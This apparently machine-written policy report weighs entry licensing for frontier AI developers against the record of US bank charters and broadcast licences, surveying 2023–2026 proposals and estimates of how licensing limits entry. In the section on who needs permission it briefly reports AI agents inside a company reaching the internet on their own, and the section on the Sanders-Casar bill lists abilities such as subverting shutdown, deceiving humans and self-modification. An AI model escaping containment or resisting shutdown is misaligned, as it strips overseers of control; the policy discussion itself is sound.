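# Entry licensing for frontier AI developers, judged by the record of bank charters and broadcast licences

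## What an entry licence is, and how bank charters and broadcast licences work

An entry licence is government permission that a firm must hold before it may do a certain kind of business. In the United States, banks, television stations and casinos need one, but software companies do not. Since 2023, people including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have proposed one for frontier AI developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Supporters hope it would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Critics expect it to do little except protect incumbents, the firms already operating when licensing begins. American governments have licensed banks for more than two centuries and broadcasters for about one, and that record can be used to test both expectations.

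### Four tools that people confuse

People who talk about "licensing AI" often run together four tools that work quite differently.

An entry licence is granted to a firm. *Skinny Charters* (Zaring, 2025) describes a bank charter this way, as a licence to engage in the business of banking. The founders cannot open until they show that they are fit to hold the licence, however good their product is. A firm that loses its licence must stop operating.

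Product approval applies to a product rather than to the company that makes it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The toy gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's technical criteria, but its maker did not need permission to be a toy company. Under product approval for AI, a developer would submit each new model to a regulator before training or releasing it, and a refusal would stop only that model.

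Registration requires developers to provide information. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national registry to which developers would report how much computation and data went into a frontier model, what tests they ran on it and what they know of its dangers. They would not have to meet any standard. Hadfield would also make commercial buyers check that a model has a valid registration, and would let the government suspend a registration when a serious risk comes to light. The government could then take a model off the market within hours, which makes this kind of registration closer to approval than its name suggests. It still differs from a licence at entry, because every developer who files an honest and complete report is registered.

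Conduct rules apply to everybody and are enforced only after someone breaks them. Under laws against fraud and discrimination, for example, anyone may start a business, and the government must prove that a firm broke the rule before punishing it. Wheeler would rely mainly on conduct rules, with a new agency to set the standards. He argues that any behaviour important enough to be a condition of a licence should also be required of developers who have no licence. But enforcement comes after the harm, and some of the harms that people fear from frontier AI would leave nobody able to sue.

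Banks are subject to all four at once. They need a charter, ask permission for some new activities, file regular financial reports, and answer to examiners and courts for what they do. So when a study finds that banks took fewer risks in a period of restricted entry, the entry restriction was only one of the controls they were under.

### Getting a bank charter

The founders of a bank in the United States first choose between a national and a state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, grants national charters, and each state's banking department grants state charters. The founders then also need approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that repays depositors when a bank fails. According to the FDIC's *Applying for Deposit Insurance* (2025), a handbook for founders, the same legal tests apply whichever charter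 they choose.

Those tests date from 1935. The FDIC must look at the bank's financial history and condition, capital, likely earnings, the character and fitness of its managers, the risk it poses to the insurance fund, the convenience and needs of the community, and whether its legal powers fit the purposes of the insurance law. For a new bank, FDIC examiners give the most weight to management and capital. The tests for national banks in the OCC's *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021) overlap heavily with these: organisers who know banking law, managers with relevant experience, enough capital for the plan, a reasonable expectation of profit, and safe operation.

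The OCC does not consider whether a town already has enough national banks, but it applies a similar test to federal savings associations, which specialise in home loans. It must find that the community needs the new institution and that the institution can open without undue injury to sound local lenders of the same kind. Economists call such rules needs tests. Older banking law contained many of them, and this surviving one explicitly protects incumbents.

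A bank's founders first meet the agencies, then file a joint application with a business plan for the first three years, financial projections and the histories of the people who will run the bank. If the OCC is satisfied, it grants preliminary approval, and the founders may hire staff and build their systems. They have 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open, or the approval lapses unless the OCC extends it. Final approval comes with the charter. The FDIC then holds the new bank to special conditions, including a minimum level of capital and yearly audits, for three more years. Under the FDIC's *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), applicants who meet the requirements get a contingent answer within 120 days. Chorazak, Freas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bank Charter Update*, a law firm's memo to clients, that this mostly moves the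 work to the months before filing.

A refusal shows what the tests involve better than the list does. In August 2026 the OCC turned down an application from the owner of bunq, a Dutch online bank, to open an American bank that would earn its money from subscriptions and card fees. The founders offered $50 million of capital, later $58.3 million, and gave shifting accounts of where it would come from. According to the OCC's *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026), nobody in the proposed management or on the board had experience with unsecured credit cards, which were to be the main lending product. The proposed chief executive planned to work part time and spend most of the year abroad. The plan set aside less for bad loans than other card banks do. The Dutch bank, which began operating in 2015, did not have a full year of profit until 2023. The owner may apply again.

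An examiner can check most of these against the experience of many earlier banks, as the OCC did when it compared bunq's loan-loss figures with those of its peers. A regulator of frontier AI developers would have only a few developers to compare, and no settled measure of how safe any of them is.

How easy it is to get a licence depends a good deal on who runs the licensing agency. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (2026), the OCC received 48 applications for new banks from 2011 to 2024, with none in three of those years, and then 40 in the next year and a half, though the tests had stayed much the same. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller since 2025, blames earlier regulators, who he says signalled that new applicants were unwelcome (OCC, 2026). By November 2026 he counted 28 approvals in two years, according to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to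 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026). His explanation is probably incomplete, since some of the new applicants deal in digital assets, a business that barely existed in 2011.

### Deposit insurance, and why depositors stop watching

Deposit insurance is a government promise to repay people whose bank fails. The FDIC insures each depositor for at least $250,000 per bank. Congress created the scheme in 1933 to stop runs, in which frightened depositors all withdraw at once and bring down even a sound bank. It has largely worked, though it has a drawback.

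Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, $90 million of it from depositors and $10 million from its owners. The bank can hold safe bonds, or it can put everything into a property scheme that will be worth either $130 million or $70 million, with equal odds. Ignoring interest, the scheme earns nothing on average. But if it succeeds the owners keep $40 million, and if it fails they lose only their $10 million, so on average they end up with $20 million, twice what the bonds would leave them. If the scheme fails, the bank owes depositors $90 million but has only $70 million, and the FDIC pays the difference.

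Without insurance, the depositors would bear that loss. If they understood the scheme, they would refuse to hand over $90 million unless the bank promised them $110 million. They would collect the $110 million half the time and $70 million the other half, which averages $90 million. The owners' average would fall back to $10 million, so they would gain nothing from the gamble. With insurance, the depositors get their $90 million either way, so they have no reason to find out what the bank is doing or to charge it for the risk. Economists call this moral hazard.

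In practice, several things reduce this effect. The FDIC charges riskier banks higher premiums, and depositors with balances above the insurance limit can still lose money. Most importantly, government examiners monitor banks in place of insured depositors. The charter tests serve the same arrangement. Because the public stands behind a bank's debts, its officials want to know who is running the bank. AI developers have no insured depositors, but their situation is similar. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt neither lend to the developer nor buy from it, so they can't respond to the risk by charging it more.

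### Getting and keeping a broadcast licence

Broadcasting requires licences because two stations on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other. Since the Radio Act of 1927, nobody may broadcast without federal permission. The FCC, which took over licensing in 1934, must grant licences according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase Congress largely left the agency to define.

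People usually enter broadcasting today by buying an existing station, and the FCC must approve the transfer. For a new station, the FCC announces a period for applications. If several applicants want the same commercial channel, they bid for it in an auction, as Congress ordered in 1997. Before that, the FCC compared the applicants in a hearing and picked the one it judged best for the public. The winner gets a permit to build and, once the station works, a licence. Justia's *Broadcast Licensing Procedures & Legal Requirements* explains that applicants must also meet other requirements, including limits on foreign ownership and a record of honest dealing.

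By statute, a broadcast licence lasts at most eight years, up from an earlier limit of three (govinfo). At renewal, the FCC asks whether the station has served the public interest and avoided serious or repeated violations. If so, it must renew the licence and may not compare the holder with rival applicants. If it finds fault, its options short of refusal include a fine, a shorter renewal term, an order to apply for renewal early, and a hearing, according to its notice to broadcasters (FCC, 2026). In 2016, it ordered a hearing on a radio company's renewal after a contestant died in a contest run by one of the company's stations.

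A bank charter has no end date, and the law does not limit how many there may be. Licences for AI developers would also have no inherent limit on their number, because physics does not limit how many firms can train a model. Any scarcity would come from the cost of computing power or from the licence itself.

### Rent, charter value and capture

Scarcity of this kind lets firms already in the market earn what economists call rent, which is profit above the competitive level that a firm earns because rivals cannot enter. Suppose the only bank in a remote town lends at 9 per cent, when banks that face competition lend at 7. On $50 million of loans, the extra two percentage points bring in $1 million a year, all of it rent. Broadcasting offers a much larger example. The big television stations occupy channels that the government originally gave away. In an auction that closed in 2017, some stations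 gave up channels so that wireless companies could use the frequencies, and the FCC puts the stations' share of the proceeds at $10.05 billion. Part of that sum reflects the natural scarcity of the airwaves, which regulators did not create.

Charter value is the worth of the future profits that a bank's owners would lose if the bank failed or the government withdrew its charter. If the owners of the small-town bank expect their extra million every year and discount future profits at 10 per cent, the protection adds $10 million to what they stand to lose. That gives them a reason to avoid the property scheme, and some economists therefore argue that protected banks are safer. The equivalent for AI developers is "licence value".

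Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. It need not involve bribes. If a licensing board of working hairdressers keeps adding training hours for newcomers but none for its own members, it is captured even if every member means well. Wheeler thinks something like this happened to broadcasting. In the Brookings essay, he recalls that licences originally came with expectations of fairness and diversity of voices, which eroded at the industry's request.

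Real cases are rarely so clear. In the mid-2000s Walmart obtained a charter from Utah for a kind of lender that a commercial company may own. As Zaring recounts, the banking industry fought the plan fiercely, and Walmart never obtained deposit insurance and withdrew its application in 2007. A critic could see this as incumbents keeping out a rival they feared. But American law has also long tried to keep banking and commerce apart, for reasons unrelated to bankers' profits, and a regulator acting on that principle would have been just as slow to approve Walmart.

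### The two claims

Supporters of entry licensing for frontier AI say that it would keep out reckless firms. They add that developers with fewer rivals would feel less pressure to cut corners in order to release first, and that a regulator can watch five firms better than fifty. Opponents say that a licence would shield incumbents from competition without reducing the risks they pose. If the most dangerous models come from the largest developers, licensing those developers would not reduce the danger. Only conditions on how they work could help, and the government could impose those on every developer without licensing entry. Supporters would reply that the conditions have force because a developer that breaks them could lose its licence.

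Scholars of licensing in general divide along much the same line. Zaring contrasts a public interest school, for which a licence manages scarcity and checks competence, with a public choice school, for which it restricts competition and extracts rent. He sensibly holds that licences often serve a public purpose and are open to abuse, but this does not tell a legislator which to expect. Wheeler firmly takes the public choice view, and his experience running a very large licensing programme gives his view weight. However, he offers no measurements, and his programme handed out a scarce public resource, which an AI licence would not. Both claims can also be true, since the rent that enriches an incumbent may give it a reason to be careful.

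Banks and broadcasters make good test cases because their rules changed. In the late 1830s some states opened banking to anyone who met published conditions while others did not, and in the twentieth century states let banks expand into new territory in different years. Economists can therefore compare similar banks that faced more or less competition at the same time, and some of their studies come close to showing cause and effect. Broadcasting has little research of that quality, but it has a century-long record of one agency choosing among applicants, first by hearing and then by auction, and holding the power to end a licence when its term ran out.

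Neither banking nor broadcasting carries a risk of human extinction. Thousands of American banks have failed, especially in the early 1930s, and the country recovered, so researchers can study bank failures statistically. The worst harm a frontier AI developer might cause could happen only once. Banking data can show whether firms protected from new competitors take fewer ordinary risks, but not whether they would take fewer rare and unrecoverable ones. Even proof that restricting entry cost bank customers more than it saved them would not settle the question for AI, where the potential loss is much larger.

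## Who would need permission to train a frontier model under current proposals

People who argue about "licensing AI" often have quite different schemes in mind. Under one bill now before Congress, nobody could train a large model without a charter. Under the arrangement that the Trump administration has run since June 2026, which many people also call licensing, anyone may train a model but officials may hold up its release. Five questions bring out most of the differences:

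- Who has to apply? It could be every AI company, or only those whose models pass some size or ability.
- What do they need permission for? It could be training a model, deploying it (releasing it to users), or both.
- Who decides? It could be a new agency, an existing one, or the White House.
- What test does an applicant have to pass?
- What happens to firms already operating? The law could exempt them, which lawyers call grandfathering, give them time to comply, or make them stop until they have a licence.

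Banking law answers all five questions, and existing banks keep their charters. Few AI proposals answer all five, and drafters most often skip the last one.

Whether a licence covers training or only deployment matters because some of the feared harms can happen before release. Someone could steal a model, or the model could break out of the system it runs on. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents inside OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. A licence that covers only deployment would not have applied to those agents.

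### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. He wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects. OpenAI would have been among the first companies to need a licence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the company openly advocated licences at the time and describes how far the politics have shifted since. Altman also changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

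In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework that went further than Altman had. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and companies whose models are used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. A small firm selling face-matching software to the police would have needed a licence even if it never trained anything near the frontier.

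Two years later the same senators dropped the licence requirement. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. The text on congress.wiki would ban anyone from deploying such a model without complying with the programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about the model, but the ban does not depend on the model's test results.

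*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discusses licences for deploying frontier models and, more tentatively, for developing them. It treats a licence as one way to enforce safety standards, which a government would have to write first. It warns that dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly and that copies of a model could spread beyond its developer's control, which are both reasons to act before deployment. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put a similar idea into a model bill. According to *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, the bill's main provisions include permits, monitoring of AI hardware and a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with emergency powers.

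*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a more elaborate proposal from the London-based campaign group ControlAI, would turn the government institutes that now test AI models into regulators, each issuing three licences.

A developer would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, about half of what outside researchers think GPT-4 took. To get the licence, it would have to submit a plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting a system down if the danger became unacceptable.

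Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if their machines could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and they would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, would reach this threshold, and a data centre of that size would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. Many companies and universities that could never train a frontier model would therefore need a licence. The threshold is presumably this low because a developer could otherwise spread a training run over many small sites.

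Companies building applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue developers in the criminal courts. It would also enforce bans that no licence could override, including on systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and on AI that improves other AI. These bans would also apply below the size thresholds.

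### What the American government did in 2026

The Trump administration began to control releases without a licensing law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of weaknesses in widely used software without human help, and restricted access to it. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider, for the first time under this administration, reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow such models to be released only after they were proved safe.

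Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to models before deployment. One clause ruled out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

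Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two strong Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive barred non-US citizens from access, but in practice the whole public lost access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. By December Anthropic was selling a later version of Fable to the public.

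OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but on June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards a general release. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved it.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it.

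The most recent step concerns companies instead of particular models. On September 29 Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the accord isn't specifically about machines that surpass humans. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A licence for AI companies might well carry similar conditions, but these six firms have no licence to lose if they break them.

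### Whether this amounts to licensing

Within weeks, critics began calling this a licensing system. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argued that the GPT-5.6 delay showed the government was not just singling out Anthropic. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same label.

The Center for American Progress makes the argument at most length. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. After what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. The Center worries most about abuse. Officials could, for example, give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the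 other without anyone outside knowing, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested.

The administration calls all this "voluntary". Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes AI as a race that America must win. CSIS thinks the government does prefer deregulation but sets that preference aside when a model crosses some threshold of danger that nobody had planned for.

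The critics are right that "voluntary" doesn't fit the Anthropic case, because export controls are binding. The argument that there is a system is weaker because it rests on one restriction and one request, and the second company may have had its own reasons to agree. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

"Licensing" is also an imprecise name for the arrangement, which does not restrict entry. A new firm could start training a frontier model tomorrow without asking anybody. The arrangement resembles product approval, except that applicants can't read the test. When the OCC refused a charter to the owner of bunq, it published its reasons, and the owner could fix the faults and apply again. A developer whose model the White House holds back has no such document to work from. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to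 let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Only one current American proposal would clearly require permission to train. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23 (H.R. 10538 in the House).

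The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the most advanced work below that level, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to decide when and how the paused work could resume.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two parts. The first covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first part is narrower in the bill as introduced, which requires a system to beat humans in most domains or tasks. The difference matters because a regulator could plausibly have applied the summary's earlier wording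 to models already on sale.

The pause would begin immediately for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill's supporters have given no date for that. A president who opposed the technology, or a Senate that refused to confirm a secretary, could prolong the pause for years.

After the pause, only companies holding a charter from the department could build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit their plans before starting on a model and get final approval before releasing it. The bill therefore combines an entry licence for the company with approval of each product, as banking law does for banks.

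The department's powers would go further than a bank examiner's in some respects. The department would monitor systems at every stage for dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and supervise the removal of those abilities. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that developers would have to open all their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, to the secretary. The secretary could also redefine "advanced" AI as the technology improved, and so decide how many companies needed a charter.

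Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years or be barred from the industry for 10. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The hardest part to apply may be a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Casar described, according to Roll Call. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for officials. Any system that can write persuasive text can write persuasive falsehoods, so a ban based only on the ability to deceive humans would cover almost every capable chatbot.

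The bill treats incumbents more strictly than banking law does, because they too would have to stop developing and then apply for a charter. It could still favour them, though. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and if companies could keep selling their existing models during the pause, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have revenue while a new competitor would have nothing to sell.

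The sponsors justify the pause partly by citing the companies' own promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each said they would halt or delay development if a model exceeded their ability to control it, but the sponsors believe none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another group that campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but asked for a more measured approach. According to Casar, some in the tech industry oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the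 pause would begin without waiting for one.

### Bills that would not require permission to train

The other main bills would let developers train models without waiting for an official's approval. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have to publish information about their models, keep a risk management plan, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. The duties grow with the developer's size, which the bill measures partly by research spending.

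The FRONTIER Act puts most of its burden on incumbents, which Franklin presents as a way to spare start-ups. A developer takes on the Act's full duties only once it is large, whereas an entry licence imposes costs on a newcomer before it has earned anything. But an official who believed that a developer was about to train something catastrophic would have many reports and no stated power to stop it.

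Senate negotiators have considered letting the government block the release of certain AI models that it judges unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft by Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers could challenge such a decision in federal court. They would also have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The draft would override state AI laws. In mid-September the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text.

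A licence and a power to block can both keep a model off the market, but they differ in what happens when the government does nothing. Under the licence in the Sanders-Casar bill, a developer could not release a model until an official approved it, so a slow or understaffed agency would hold back every applicant, including those with harmless models. Under the Senate draft, a developer could release a model unless an official blocked it, so a slow agency could let dangerous models through.

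Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would extend the power to models already in use. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

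None of these bills appears to have reached a final vote by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The next Congress may be friendlier to Sanders and Casar's bill. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control, but Democrats won a majority in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the party's agenda. Wilkins thinks it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will agree. Even if they do, the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

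### Laws already passed in the states and Europe

The states have gone further than Congress, though none of them licenses developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. CSIS finds that these laws and the European rules all require developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and act to reduce them. Illinois also requires an outside evaluation. New York and California considered the same requirement but dropped it before the final text. California's governor had already vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

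The European Union's AI Act comes a little closer to a licence. A developer whose model passes 10^25 training operations must notify the European Commission but does not need its permission. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk.

ARI complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That fairly describes the state laws, which mainly require a developer to disclose and follow a plan it wrote itself. The Sanders-Casar bill would be an exception if the new department wrote demanding rules, but it is uncertain whether any regulator can yet tell adequate practices from inadequate ones.

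### Britain and China

The United Kingdom does not require a licence to train or release a frontier model. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not yet introduced a bill. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants such principles to come before a dedicated British law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. ControlAI's proposal to turn the institute into a licensing authority therefore has no official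 backing.

China does require something close to a licence, though officials call it filing. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment deals largely with what the system writes. Companies test it with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of its answers must be acceptable under a national standard that puts political content first. Existing companies had to file too. Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public in August 2023, only after approval. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, so the rule has not kept the market small. The rule does not cover training, so a laboratory that keeps a dangerous model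 for its own use does not have to file.

### The answers side by side

| Proposal or practice | Who must apply | For what | To whom | By what test | Firms already operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Developers of advanced general-purpose models or high-risk uses | Development | A new independent body | Risk management, testing, incident reports | Not addressed |
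| S. 2938 (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Deployment | Department of Energy | Taking part in its evaluations | No known exemption |
| ControlAI's training licence | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Training | National AI regulator | Plan for reducing risks and shutting down | No exemption proposed |
| American practice since June 2026 | Nobody by law; in practice, leading developers | Release | Commerce Department and White House | Unpublished | The only firms affected so far |
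| White House accord (2026) | Nobody; six companies made promises | Nothing | No licensing body | Safety teams and outside auditors | They are the signatories |
| Sanders-Casar bill (2026) | Companies that build or sell advanced AI, at first above 10^25 operations | Training and deployment | New Department of AI | Rules still to be written | Must stop development, then get a charter |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Nobody; developers report | Nothing | No licensing body | Audits and reports | Largest carry most duties |
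| Senate draft (2026) | Nobody; officials may block a release | Nothing in advance | Testing body in dispute | Whether the model is unsafe | Covered if their models are among the most capable |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | Nothing | No licensing body | Testing by agreement | No new duties yet |
| China's filing rules | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Offering the service | Cyberspace Administration | Security and content tests | Had to file as well |

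No proposal in the table openly exempts incumbents, but a licensing test can still favour them. ControlAI would ask applicants for a plan that matches the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. According to CSIS, 20 leading AI companies signed those commitments, so most of the likely incumbents have already promised to write such a plan, which a newcomer would have to produce from scratch.

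## Estimating how many firms a licence keeps out

A licence protects incumbents only from rivals that would otherwise have entered, and nobody can count firms that never opened. Economists estimate how many were kept out by comparing the number that entered under the licence with the number that would have entered without it. The second figure is always partly a guess, and most of the argument about bank charters is over how to estimate it.

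Most people deterred by a licence never apply, so counting refusals doesn't measure how many firms it keeps out. The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), a table of applications since 1990, lists none for 2012, 2014 or 2015, so the agency turned nobody down in those years. In the 1990s it received 813 applications and approved 695. A count of refusals would therefore make the 1990s look stricter than those three years.

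A better guess comes from looking at how many firms entered at a time or place where the licence was easier to get. The researcher then has to allow for whatever else differed, such as the cost of starting up and the demand for loans. Profits are the hardest to allow for, because high profits attract new firms but a licence that keeps new firms out also raises profits.

### The Banking Act of 1935

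In 1920 the United States had about 29,000 commercial banks, more than twice as many as in 1900. The OCC's *Studies in Banking Competition and the Banking Structure* (1966) counts more than 5,000 suspensions between 1921 and 1929, when most of the economy was prospering, and another 9,000 failures from 1930 to 1933. By the end of 1934 about 15,400 banks were left.

Before federal deposit insurance, the states and the federal government competed to charter banks. Founders refused by one could apply to the other, so neither could keep many people out. Deposit insurance changed this because a new state bank that wanted it had to satisfy the FDIC or join the Federal Reserve, and the Banking Act of 1935 required federal officials to consider whether the community needed the bank.

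Peltzman (1965), in *Entry in commercial banking*, compared entry before the Act with entry from 1936 to 1962, allowing for changes in bank profits, and found that the Act had cut entry by at least half. Edwards and Edwards (1974), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Regulation*, objected that Peltzman had treated profits as unaffected by entry.

Suppose, for example, that without the Act founders would open 100 banks a year and banks would earn 8 per cent. The Act cuts openings to 50, and with fewer rivals banks earn 10 per cent. A researcher who knows that higher profits attract more founders calculates that at 10 per cent they would have opened 130 banks, and reports that the Act cut entry by 62 per cent. The true figure is 50 per cent, because without the Act banks would have earned only 8 per cent and founders would have opened 100. Edwards and Edwards thought that Peltzman had overstated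 the effect but agreed that it was large.

In 1985 an economist at one of the regional Federal Reserve banks avoided the problem by leaving profits out and counting openings. The count treated reopened banks as new and skipped 1933 and 1934, when many suspended banks reopened. New banks opened each year at a rate of about 1.7 per cent of the existing number from 1921 to 1935, and 0.7 per cent from 1936 to 1962. With roughly 14,000 banks in the country, the lower rate meant about 100 openings a year instead of 240.

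The Act may not have caused the whole fall. The later period includes the end of the Depression and a world war, and after the failures of the 1920s founders and their backers might have been warier under any law. Pakonen (1970), in *Branch Versus Unit Banking*, adjusted for economic conditions, counted new branches as well as new banks, and still put the fall at about 60 per cent. But all these estimates compare the years before and after a single date, so they can't separate the effect of the needs test from the effects of other changes in the mid-1930s, including deposit insurance.

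Pakonen also found that entry fell by 70 per cent in states that banned branches, but by 40 per cent in states where banks could open branches statewide. Pakonen suggests that officials would rather approve a branch than a new bank, since they know more about the applicant and a parent bank can cover a branch's early losses. A licence of this kind restricts newcomers more than it restricts the growth of incumbents.

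### What changed under James Saxon

James Saxon, who became Comptroller of the Currency in November 1961, thought his predecessors had been too strict. The number of banking offices had grown by 32 per cent between 1946 and 1960, while the economy had grown by 56 per cent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) argued in its 1966 volume that officials regulate entry to keep the banking system sound, and that existing banks have no right to protection from competitors. It accepted that some new banks would fail, since the only way to rule out such failures would be to allow no new banks. Storrs (2019), in *This will drive them wild…wild*, writes that Saxon's new charters broke up "Rotary Club cartels" in many small towns.

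This episode is better evidence than the 1935 change because Saxon controlled national charters but not state ones. State banks faced the same economy, but their regulators had not changed policy in the same way.

| Year | New national banks | New state banks |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 26 | 86 |
| 1962 | 65 | 120 |
| 1963 | 164 | 136 |
| 1964 | 205 | 136 |

The number of state banks opened each year rose by 58 per cent between 1961 and 1964. If national bank openings had risen at the same rate, about 41 would have opened in 1964. In fact 205 opened, so a rough estimate is that Saxon's policy added 164 that year. The estimate is too high if some founders would otherwise have taken a state charter, and too low if state officials eased their own rules to keep up with Saxon.

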